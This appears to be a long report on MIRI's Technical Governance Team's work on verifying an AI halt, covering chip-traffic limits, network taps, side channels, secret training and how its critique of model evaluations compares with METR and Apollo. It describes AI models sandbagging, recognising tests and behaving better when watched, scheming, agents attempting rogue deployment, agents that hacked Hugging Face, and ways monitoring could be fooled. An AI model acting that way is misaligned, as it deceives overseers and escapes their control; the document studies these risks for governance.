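To train a large model, developers usually put copies of it on many groups of chips, called pods. Each pod works on different data, and after every step the pods exchange the corrections they have calculated. Pods that only answer users' questions don't need to exchange data with one another, and the text they receive and send is very little data by comparison. If inspectors slowed the connections between pods enough, training would become impractical but chatbots would still work.

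Scher and Thiergart compared the data traffic needed for training and for answering questions with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. In training, a pod of 128 H100s had to send and receive about 812 gigabytes of corrections every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. The same pod answering questions would need at most about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

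Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication between chips. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a ten-thousandfold reduction, which lowered the rate needed for training to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggested an illustrative limit of 125 kilobytes per second, about a hundredth of that rate. Loading the model onto the chips at that speed would take 75 days, so inspectors would have to allow occasional faster transfers.

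In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), supervised by Scher, tested the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second on a small setup of two connected machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while a chatbot workload averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to the limit, at around 700 kilobytes per second. A training method designed to communicate rarely cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its periodic bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second still set off the alarm.

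The experiment shows that the gap Scher and Thiergart calculated exists on real hardware, at least with four chips and small models. It doesn't show that the system would stop a government from cheating, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their version is trivial to fool because the monitoring software runs on the suspect's machines. They also didn't test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks many times. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference and relatively little conventional training, so its traffic might look like ordinary inference.

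The traffic limit also wouldn't stop a pod from training a model by itself. At the draft's speeds, a pod of 128 H100s would take about 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only three months to reach 10²⁴. Traffic limits on pods of this size are therefore a good way to enforce a high threshold, but they work poorly for the lower one the team chose. Inspectors would need smaller pods or a second method to enforce that threshold.

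### Recording the traffic

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes recording what the data is, whereas a speed limit measures how much of it moves. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model, contain too little information to catch secret development, and wants records detailed enough to identify every use of a model.

His system relies on network taps, simple devices on the cables that carry data in and out of a group of chips. A tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short code that anyone with the original data can recompute but that can't be turned back into the data. Foreign inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the data centre's owner would keep the data. Later the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to put the matching data into a sealed room on the site. Computers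 belonging to each side would repeat the work there and release a verdict only if their results matched. An owner who had destroyed or altered the data would fail the test.

Cankaya designed it this way because he doesn't think rival states will ever trust the same complicated chip. He notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. He wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. His system is still a design, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two other groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype taps.

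Taps work only if nearly all the data goes through them. Engineers call any other route a side channel, and a state might hide equipment that creates one. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), based on three weeks' research, argues that inspectors could allow a few thousand bits per second through side channels, because moving a model of 70 billion parameters at 5,000 bits per second would take more than three years.

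Inspectors could limit how much data a channel can carry by weakening the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and by raising the background noise with jammers. The channel's maximum data rate is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the width of its frequency range, S is the signal's power and N is the noise's power. To cut a channel one gigahertz wide down to 1,000 bits per second, inspectors would have to make the signal more than a million times weaker than the noise. MIRI reports that some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by far more than that, although an AI cluster also needs openings for air, water and cables.

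The system's parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks of chips worth about $32 million. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking ten racks apart could ruin tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. Nobody has yet built the whole system or tested it by attacking it, and MIRI says governments would probably want to do both before trusting it.

### Trusted execution environments

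Computer companies already sell trusted execution environments, which are designed to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that each is an isolated part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only when a calculation needs it. The hardware can also confirm which software it is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could use such an environment to test a model with software they had approved together, without either seeing the other's secrets.

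In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), written during the team's fellowship, Gloria Z thinks trusted execution environments (TEEs) could be a robust way to restrict and monitor the use of AI, but isn't sure that the security assumptions behind them are acceptable. A recent commercial example gives some reason for doubt. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system that Meta built so that even Meta couldn't read users' messages. The audit found several flaws that broke this protection, and Meta fixed them before launch. A treaty would also have to survive flaws that a government found and kept secret.

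### How soon could any of this be ready?

Estimates of how soon verification could be ready vary with how much people expect inspectors to see. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but still judges that serious effort could make AI in data centres verifiable within a few years. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that a year could be enough for a first set of measures, such as frequently wiping the chips' memory and recomputing their outputs. It does not claim that a year would be enough if an agreement began when AI was already inventing new algorithms quickly.

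Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that governments with the political will could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because more access for inspectors can make up for missing technology. They also wrote that most of the methods they had studied were years from being ready. If both are right, the countries least willing to admit inspectors would have to wait longest for an agreement.

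### Secret projects

The draft agreement lets clusters of up to 16 H100s go undeclared, so inspectors may not know about them. In 2026 the team noticed that a government could in principle connect many of these clusters over the internet and train one large model on them. The draft already forbade this, but inspectors might have struggled to prove what any one cluster was for.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that estimates how well such a network would train. The team then changed the draft so that owners must also declare any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulations, the new rule nearly doubled the cost of a secret frontier-sized run and made it need five times as many sites. The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried,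 so the exact figures are uncertain.

Doubling the cost wouldn't stop a state with billions to spend. The extra sites are a bigger problem for it, because each one needs equipment and visits from technicians. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites, any of which could lead inspectors to the others. The draft also protects people who report one. If 1,000 people knew about a project and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would is about 1 in 23,000. People in a police state would act less independently, because they share the same fear of reporting.

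The number of people matters even more. If only 50 people knew about the project, the chance that nobody would report it is about 61%. Scher and Thiergart therefore also propose that governments keep track of the experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chipmaking, who they think number only in the hundreds to thousands. One of the team's workshop papers from June 2026, which MIRI has summarised, examines how far training across scattered sites threatens efforts to govern AI through chips. The threat depends largely on how many chips a dangerous project needs, and that number is falling.

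### How fast does a FLOP limit go out of date?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it will drop from its current level C to a limit L in log(C/L) ÷ log(r) years. The table applies this formula to an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a year | Years until it needs no approval (10²² FLOP) |
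|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The third column is the most worrying, because inspectors wouldn't be watching a cluster of 16 H100s at all.

The rate of 3, which the draft agreement also uses, comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart already called it extremely rapid. The rate of 60 comes from the title of the team's own analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI says the new analysis indicates that this kind of progress may be much faster than many people had expected, but the figure is uncertain, as the "might" in the title suggests. The rate of 16 is an intermediate case.

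Part of the gap may come from what people are measuring. "Catch-up" progress means matching an ability that another model already has. A developer who is catching up knows the goal is possible and can often learn from the leader's methods or outputs. If a halt began today, governments could use the catch-up rate to estimate how soon a small group could match the best existing models. The rate is less useful for predicting when someone could build superintelligence, because there would be no leader to copy.

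All of these rates also come from years when thousands of researchers worked openly and shared many of their results. The draft's limits on research are meant to lower the rate, and would have to lower it drastically. To keep an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP above the 10²⁴ limit for 30 years, governments would have to hold progress to about 17% a year. They could lower the limit instead, but then inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring consumer hardware could raise major privacy problems.

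### Computing power used after training

A limit on training counts only the computing operations (FLOP) used to make a model. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which researchers call inference scaling. In August 2026 the team published a fellowship project, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which MIRI says investigates these trends and what they mean for governing AI.

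Extra computing at the time of use can weaken a limit on training. Suppose it could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. For an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, efficiency gains would then have to reduce that figure only tenfold, instead of a hundredfold, to fit under the 10²⁴ limit. If training requirements fell by a factor of 3 each year, that would take 2.1 years instead of 4.2. The factor of ten is only an assumption, and the real figure probably differs a lot between tasks.

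Scher and Thiergart raised a related problem in 2024. Models can produce the data that later models learn from, so most of the cost of training might one day come from running models (inference) rather than adjusting them. A limit on traffic between pods would hardly slow inference. Governments would then have to monitor it, which is harder because they would need to know about every copy of a model, and people can already run small models on a laptop.

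They conclude that the best chance may be to keep a dangerous model inside a few guarded data centres from the start. Security good enough to protect it from the most capable states could take many years to develop.

### How much could inspectors afford to miss?

If MIRI is right about alignment, one secret superintelligence could kill everyone, so inspectors would have to catch every serious attempt to build one before it succeeded. Arms control treaties, by contrast, can usually survive some cheating. A country that hid a few extra missiles would gain a small advantage, and its rivals would have time to respond when they found out.

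Governments would also have to keep checking for decades. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone completes a fatal project unnoticed. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is 26%. To keep it below 5%, the yearly chance would have to stay under about 1 in 600, even as better algorithms made secret projects smaller.

Random inspections alone would struggle to meet that standard. If a fraction p of the machines hides something, and inspectors always recognise it when they open a machine, then checking n machines finds at least one that does with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. MIRI uses this formula for hidden hardware. Checking ten racks would have about a 65% chance of catching a country that had tampered with a tenth of its racks, but a chance of under 10% if it had tampered with one in a hundred.

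Cankaya argues that inspectors don't need to make cheating impossible, because a government cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time. It should be deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, is greater than what it expects to gain. This argument is reasonable for most violations but weakest for the one MIRI fears most, because a government that believed it could control a superintelligence might expect an enormous gain from building one and accept a high risk of getting caught. A government that shared MIRI's pessimism would see nothing to gain, so verification has to work best against the countries least convinced of the danger.

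Cankaya leaves open how much secret work would matter, including how many training runs and of what size. Inspectors need some answer to that to decide how many racks to open. Scher and Thiergart add that today's methods would probably fail if a superintelligent AI were helping the cheater, so finding a secret project after it had built one would do little good.

More sensitive inspections would also produce more false alarms. Cankaya expects the system to check millions of uses of AI every day, so even one false alarm per million checks would mean a few each day, and a broken chip or a software bug can look just like cheating. He warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as a violation, but that cheats would feel safer if governments dismissed every alarm as a fault. He wants the two sides to test the equipment for typical errors and agree in advance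 on how to investigate an alarm.

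## How does the agenda differ from that of nonprofits built around evaluations?

Chip inspectors could tell a government how much computing another country is doing, but not how dangerous the resulting models are. Finding that out requires testing the models. A few organisations exist mainly to run these tests, which are called evaluations.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. These agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Like the Technical Governance Team, METR grew out of an organisation that worked on alignment. It began inside the Alignment Research Center as ARC Evals and took its present name in December 2023. Its co-founder Beth Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to AXRP's podcast interview *AI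 Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024).

Apollo Research specialises in research on scheming, in which an AI pursues its own goals while appearing to be aligned. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published what it calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme. It is no longer a nonprofit. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose, and it now sells software that monitors AI agents.

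### Five points of comparison

| | Technical Governance Team | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about alignment | Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and learning how may take decades | Superficial attempts at alignment can produce flattery or deception, and it is hard to predict when or how people might lose control | Alignment is solvable if researchers understand scheming |
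| Question | How could governments stop AI development and check that others had stopped? | Are developers on track to lose control of their agents? | How does scheming arise, and how can people detect and prevent it? |
| Main product | A draft agreement and designs for verification | Measurements of what agents can do, and reviews of companies' safety claims | Tests for scheming, and monitoring software |
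| Audience | Governments, especially US national security officials | The public, governments and AI companies | AI developers, businesses that use agents, and governments |
| Success | A halt that lasts until it is safe to resume, or at least the ability to order one | The world sees dangers early enough to avoid catastrophic mistakes | Developers build and use AI securely |

METR's fears are closer to MIRI's than its work might suggest. In describing its mission, METR says humanity could lose control of systems that are broadly more capable than people, and that events might move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious. MIRI's team concludes that governments should halt AI development before the danger is obvious, while METR concludes that the world needs "evidence-backed early warnings" and ways to check what developers are doing about the risk. The two groups mainly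 disagree about whether useful warnings will come in time, and someone very worried about alignment could still expect them to.

Apollo is more hopeful than MIRI about alignment. It writes that understanding scheming "is what makes alignment solvable", which gives it a reason to study today's models closely. MIRI would probably agree that scheming is worth understanding, but doesn't expect anyone to understand it well enough before somebody builds a superintelligence.

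METR also depends on AI companies for access. It takes no money from them or from employees of frontier companies, but they give it free use of their models, and it often needs their permission to see anything the public can't. The team needs nothing from the companies, so it can propose shutting down their main line of work without losing access it relies on. Without those ties, it also knows less about what is happening inside them. METR also has far more money. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, nearly nine times what MIRI had expected to spend on all its work that year.

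In 2024, when the team was still working mostly on improving existing rules, METR and MIRI both commented on the US proposals for reporting large training runs and managing misuse. METR wanted the misuse guidance to go further on finding out what models can do and making their safeguards robust.

### The case for tying safeguards to tests

The evaluators' best argument is about getting people to agree. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* explained it in September 2023, when the group was still ARC Evals. Under such a policy, a company names the dangerous abilities that its present safeguards couldn't handle and tests its models for them. If a model has one, the company must improve its safeguards or stop making more capable models until it does.

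METR gave the example of a model that could walk a terrorist through making a biological weapon. Before building such a model, a company would need security good enough to stop anyone from stealing it. Until the company also had reliable ways to stop the model from helping with weapons, it could keep the model but not let anyone use it, even its own staff. For a model that could cause human extinction, METR thought that adequate safeguards might require major scientific advances, and that a policy might commit the company to pause indefinitely.

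People who disagree about the risk from AI can still agree to a rule that requires a pause if tests reveal a dangerous ability. Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 5% chance of such a result in the next two years, and a pessimist thinks the chance is 90%. Both can accept the rule, the optimist because a pause seems unlikely and the pessimist because it seems nearly certain. A campaign for an immediate halt first has to change the optimist's mind about the risk.

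A company can also adopt a policy much faster than a government can pass a law. METR hoped that companies would find out which tests were practical, outsiders would criticise the results, and regulators would later have working methods to copy and experienced people to hire. METR also says on the page that it doesn't expect voluntary promises to be enough. It edited that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that the wording seemed to treat conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, global and reliable pause. METR said that its staff held varying views on pausing.

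METR's argument depends on the tests being "sufficiently accurate". The pessimist in the example gets a pause only if the tests find the danger. MIRI expects the most dangerous models to behave well until they can win, so a MIRI pessimist might sign the policy and get no pause because every model passes the tests.

### What a test can't establish

The team published its critique in two papers in late 2024, when Thiergart still led it. The more general paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), begins by explaining that tests are good at setting a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can. But a failure doesn't set an upper bound, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

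Their best example comes from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and working methods, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had used the first result to decide how much protection was needed would have badly underestimated the model.

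This matters less for misuse than for loss of control. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of a model than criminals or foreign spies could. That is hard, but evaluators can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without its safety training. A misaligned model acting on its own might be better at using its abilities than any evaluator is at finding them.

Such a model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can sometimes prevent this with extra training on examples of the task, but they have no examples of an attack that no human has thought of. They can also set a trap, known as a honeypot, in which the model seems able to do harm without being noticed. If it does harm, they learn that it is misaligned, but if it behaves, it may only have recognised the trap.

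The same test result can reassure some people more than others. Suppose safe models always pass a test and dangerous ones pass one time in ten. Someone who thought a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous would lower that to about 1% after it passed. Someone who started at 90% would still be at about 47%. If dangerous models hid well enough to pass nine times in ten, the second person would only come down to about 89%. Pessimists about alignment therefore find a pass less reassuring, both because they start out thinking the model is more likely to be dangerous and because they think a dangerous model is more likely to pass.

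Companies also try to predict what their next models will do by testing for precursors, simpler abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a company might check for basic hacking skills and, if it finds none, assume that it can safely train a somewhat larger model. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the dangerous ability might follow the precursor so closely that it arrives before the next scheduled test, or that both might appear together because the same improvement caused them. Testing more often would help only in the first case.

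The other paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), lists the assumptions a company makes when it relies on tests, three about existing models and seven about future ones. The table gives Barnett and Thiergart's view of the first three.

| Assumption | For misuse by people | For a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have thought of every way the model could do harm | Perhaps justifiable, with outside experts | Much harder, since the model may notice things people don't |
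| A model that fails the practice task would fail at the real one | Potentially justifiable | Unclear how to justify |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full relevant abilities | Perhaps justifiable, if evaluators have tools that attackers lack | Unclear how to justify |

They want the law to make developers publish such a list and defend each item to independent experts. Development would have to stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the developer couldn't justify its assumptions. By their own account, nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for a model acting on its own, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly to frontier models would have to stop work on them at once. They present the proposal as a practical step toward transparency, and it sounds more modest than a treaty, but it was already close to a call for a halt, six months before the team's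 research agenda openly made one.

### How the evaluators answer

Much of the team's critique repeats what evaluators had already admitted. METR wrote in 2023 that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new and might not produce reliable warnings. In January 2025, a few weeks after the team's second paper, METR published a post explaining why testing models before release is "not an adequate framework for AI risk management". A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model could do damage in that time.

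METR has since widened its work from what agents can do to what they might do without permission, and whether anyone would notice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whole companies instead of single models. It examines whether their internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. This is a good reply to the complaint that tests can't set an upper bound on ability. Even if evaluators can't rule out the means or the motive, they may still be able to show that the company's monitoring would catch an attempt.

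To check the monitoring, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal systems. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that the testers at both companies found new vulnerabilities, which the companies could then try to fix. This approach works best with agents that aren't much better than people at finding security holes. It doesn't address the team's concern about a superhuman system, which might find a way out that no human tester had thought of.

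Apollo answers the point about motives by studying them directly. It has tested whether training with explicit rules against lying, sandbagging and other hidden misconduct can stop models from scheming. A summary of an interview by podcast host Robert Wiblin about this work compares the difficulty to managing traders at a hedge fund. If a fund runs workshops on following the rules but promotes whoever makes the most money, its traders learn to spot the checks and hide their violations.

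Barnett and Thiergart see a continuing role for evaluators, whose tests they call useful for science, for preparing society and for giving governments shared facts to argue from. They mainly object to letting developers continue as long as no test has found a danger. METR's 2023 page relies on that default, at least until governments adopt something stricter, while MIRI's team would make developers show first that their models are safe.

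### What happened to measurement in 2026

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI agent can complete. METR first determines how long a skilled person takes to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, usually by paying people to do them. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate changes as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

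METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that on 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR (2026) had already explained in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

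The warning gives the team some support, since for the strongest models METR's best-known measure had become roughly the lower bound that Barnett and Thiergart described. But METR's immediate problem is a shortage of long tasks, and it now has the money to make more, while Barnett and Thiergart described a limit that would remain however many tasks METR made. The warning is more troubling for a government that wants to write a number into law, because the measure stopped working at about the level of ability where the government would most want to use it.

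Evidence that models recognise tests supports the team more directly. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) wrote that AI systems are typically aware when somebody is testing them, and that they can and do choose to behave better. Two years earlier, this behaviour had been mostly a theoretical worry about future systems. METR is looking into more realistic simulations and tools that detect when a model is thinking about being tested, but it isn't sure that realistic enough simulations are feasible. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it once was, although behaving better in tests doesn't show that the models are hiding a plan to take over, since people also behave better when someone is watching.

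Evaluators also had successes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey with a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. This is close to the outside review that *Declare and Justify* had asked for. METR (2026) had found the evidence generally clear in an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which it saw unredacted, so its reviews do more than improve the company's reputation.

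### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version, which changed the policy's most important promise. Under the old policy, the company would stop training if a model passed a certain threshold and Anthropic couldn't be certain that it would be safe. Semafor reports that the new policy replaces this with more flexible responses. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

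The change is the year's clearest evidence against relying on companies to pause themselves. Anthropic withdrew its promise when competition was making it hard to keep, which is when the promise was supposed to matter most. The team had warned in 2024 that companies would face strong pressure to explain away a bad test result, but in this case Anthropic changed the rule itself.

METR had partly expected this. On its 2023 page, it suggested that a company might write in an exception allowing it to continue if other developers' progress created unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that what it was doing was no longer safe. In October 2023, METR edited the page to add that it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The episode is a setback for the method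 METR helped to design, but it does not refute what METR believed about that method.

It also doesn't settle the dispute about measurement, since the executive cited competition, not a faulty test. A company with perfect tests could have made the same decision. And it doesn't show that a global halt is necessary, because a law requiring every American developer to pause at the same threshold would reduce some of the competitive pressure, though not the pressure from abroad.

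The new policy added some things that evaluators wanted. Researchers at GovAI, a group that studies AI governance, say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they first reacted badly, mainly because dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the new safety roadmap and regular risk reports, although both still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

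### Evaluators inside the companies

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their own analysis in August. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR. The investigation shows that outsiders can be useful after an accident, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have prevented this one.

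In a post of 29 September, Apollo Research argued that useful outside testing requires embedded evaluators, who work with a company and have the same access as its employees. Evaluators have often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo thinks that this kind of testing couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

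By then Anthropic and OpenAI had promised something similar. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. These promises favour the evaluators, who had spent years showing companies that outside testing was possible. The team can claim a little credit for the idea, because Barnett and Thiergart had recommended in 2024 that auditors get the same access as developers.

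Embedding evaluators inside a company solves the problem of testing too late. It may also help with models that recognise tests, since the evaluators can see how a model behaves in ordinary work. But the promises to embed evaluators are voluntary, as the promise to pause was, and access doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop a training run. Access also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

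### Where each needs the other

The team's draft agreement limits training by FLOP partly so that governments won't have to rely on tests. But governments won't sign anything unless they are worried, and if they build an Off Switch first, they will need a way to decide when to use it. Barnett and Thiergart wrote that tests can show "the latest point at which action must be taken". A government could treat an alarming result as a reason to stop without treating a reassuring one as permission to continue. METR's measurements would then be valuable to the team even if all the team's criticisms of them are right.

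Evaluators would also have work to do during a halt. Under the draft, inspectors could pause an approved training run if the unfinished model showed worrying abilities, so someone would have to test it. Before the halt ends, the team wants researchers to agree that their alignment methods would work on a superintelligence, but it has argued in its own papers that no existing test gives robust evidence that a model is aligned. Unless someone develops a better test, perhaps from work like Apollo's on scheming, governments would have no good way to tell when the halt could end.

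Evaluators need someone who can act on what they find. METR could publish its objections to Anthropic's report in May, but it couldn't make the company address them. Some of its policy advice would help with this. In 2025 METR urged the US government to prepare to require developers to report training runs and accept outside oversight of their safety plans above some threshold of scale, and to strengthen their security above some threshold of ability. Those are rules for continuing development, but a government that had them would already know who was training large models and have some authority over those developers.

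Some of the team's work on verification would help evaluators too. Scher and Thiergart studied how a country could prove that its test results came from the model it claimed to have tested, which matters to any regulator who relies on a developer's results. Rep. Lieu's office reports that one bill in Congress would let federal authorities halt AI models and another would make developers submit their most powerful ones to independent security audits. If both passed, an auditor who found a serious danger could report it to an official with the power to stop the model.

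## How have policymakers received work that assumes a halt?

Officials need legal authority to stop a dangerous AI model, and MIRI was asking Congress to grant it before the Technical Governance Team existed. Since then, many more politicians have begun to worry that AI could cause human extinction, and a few have proposed banning superintelligence. This doesn't mean that governments use the team's technical work. A senator may invite MIRI without believing its warning, or believe the warning without wanting a halt. Even senators who want a halt may not have read anything about chip inspections.

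### The Senate forum of 2023

In November 2023 Chuck Schumer and three other senators invited Bourgon to a forum on risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". He told them in his written statement, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He wanted global checks to stop anyone from building such AI until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe.

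That is the aim of a halt, but Bourgon didn't ask the senators to stop the work then under way. He wrote that existing systems posed no existential threat, and most of his requests were for things the government could do while companies carried on:

- set up an office with the power to license frontier AI development
- until then, make companies test for dangerous abilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute, which could stop development in a national security emergency
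- keep a registry of advanced chips, with their locations, owners and uses
- spend more on enforcing export controls
- pay for research into ways to verify whether a group of chips is being used to develop AI
- lead a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI and would keep advanced chips away from everyone else

He also pointed out that President Biden's recent executive order on AI required developers to report the results of their safety tests but didn't clearly require them to run any, so a company could avoid awkward reports by not testing.

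The registry and the verification research later became two of the team's main subjects. Bourgon proposed them to the Senate three months before Thiergart founded the team, basing them on MIRI's view of alignment and on the fact that advanced chips are hard to get. So MIRI's leaders had linked their pessimism to chips before the team began its first, broader programme.

Congress did not act on most of this. Nearly three years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Congress had done little to rein in the AI industry. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to show their models to the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Bourgon had asked for a compulsory process.

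The invitation shows that senators were willing to hear an extreme view at a meeting about extreme risks. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article is weaker evidence that policymakers were willing to listen. Stewart wrote that it prompted "some concerned questioning" at a White House press briefing, but reporters ask the questions at those briefings.

### The summer of 2026

Politicians began talking about extinction much more after July 2026. The podcast host Robert Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did more than anything else to build support in Congress for acting on AI. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that British Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene in the "unsafe development of super intelligence". Jones argued that governments had to step in whether or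 not the warnings from AI companies' staff were genuine.

In the United States, the attention comes from both parties. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". It also mentions an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, whose signatories included Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

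The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that AI regulation is moving from technology ministries to defence and security agencies, which are more willing to restrict a technology despite the economic cost. The team had bet on this shift when it wrote its 2025 agenda partly for national security officials.

It's hard to say how much of this attention MIRI earned. Since 2024, MIRI has tried to tell policymakers about the need for a global halt, most recently through an op-ed in *The Hill*, and it may have helped some of them see the July attack as a warning rather than just a security breach. But Wiblin mainly credits the attack itself and a resignation from an AI company.

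### Two bills to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, another Labour MP, introduced a bill in the House of Commons that would forbid anyone to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and systems that might lead to superintelligence. ControlAI, the nonprofit that Miotti runs, drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

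Within days, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first main debate, for 13 November. Mondaq thought the bill was unlikely to get much further, because backbench bills rarely become law without government support and MPs often use them to draw attention to a problem. The government had also rejected a "kill switch" for shutting down AI models in an emergency, a much smaller measure than a ban.

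In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI (Sanders, 2026, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*). In September he called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill that he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September would impose that ban and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

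The table compares the two bills with the team's draft agreement.
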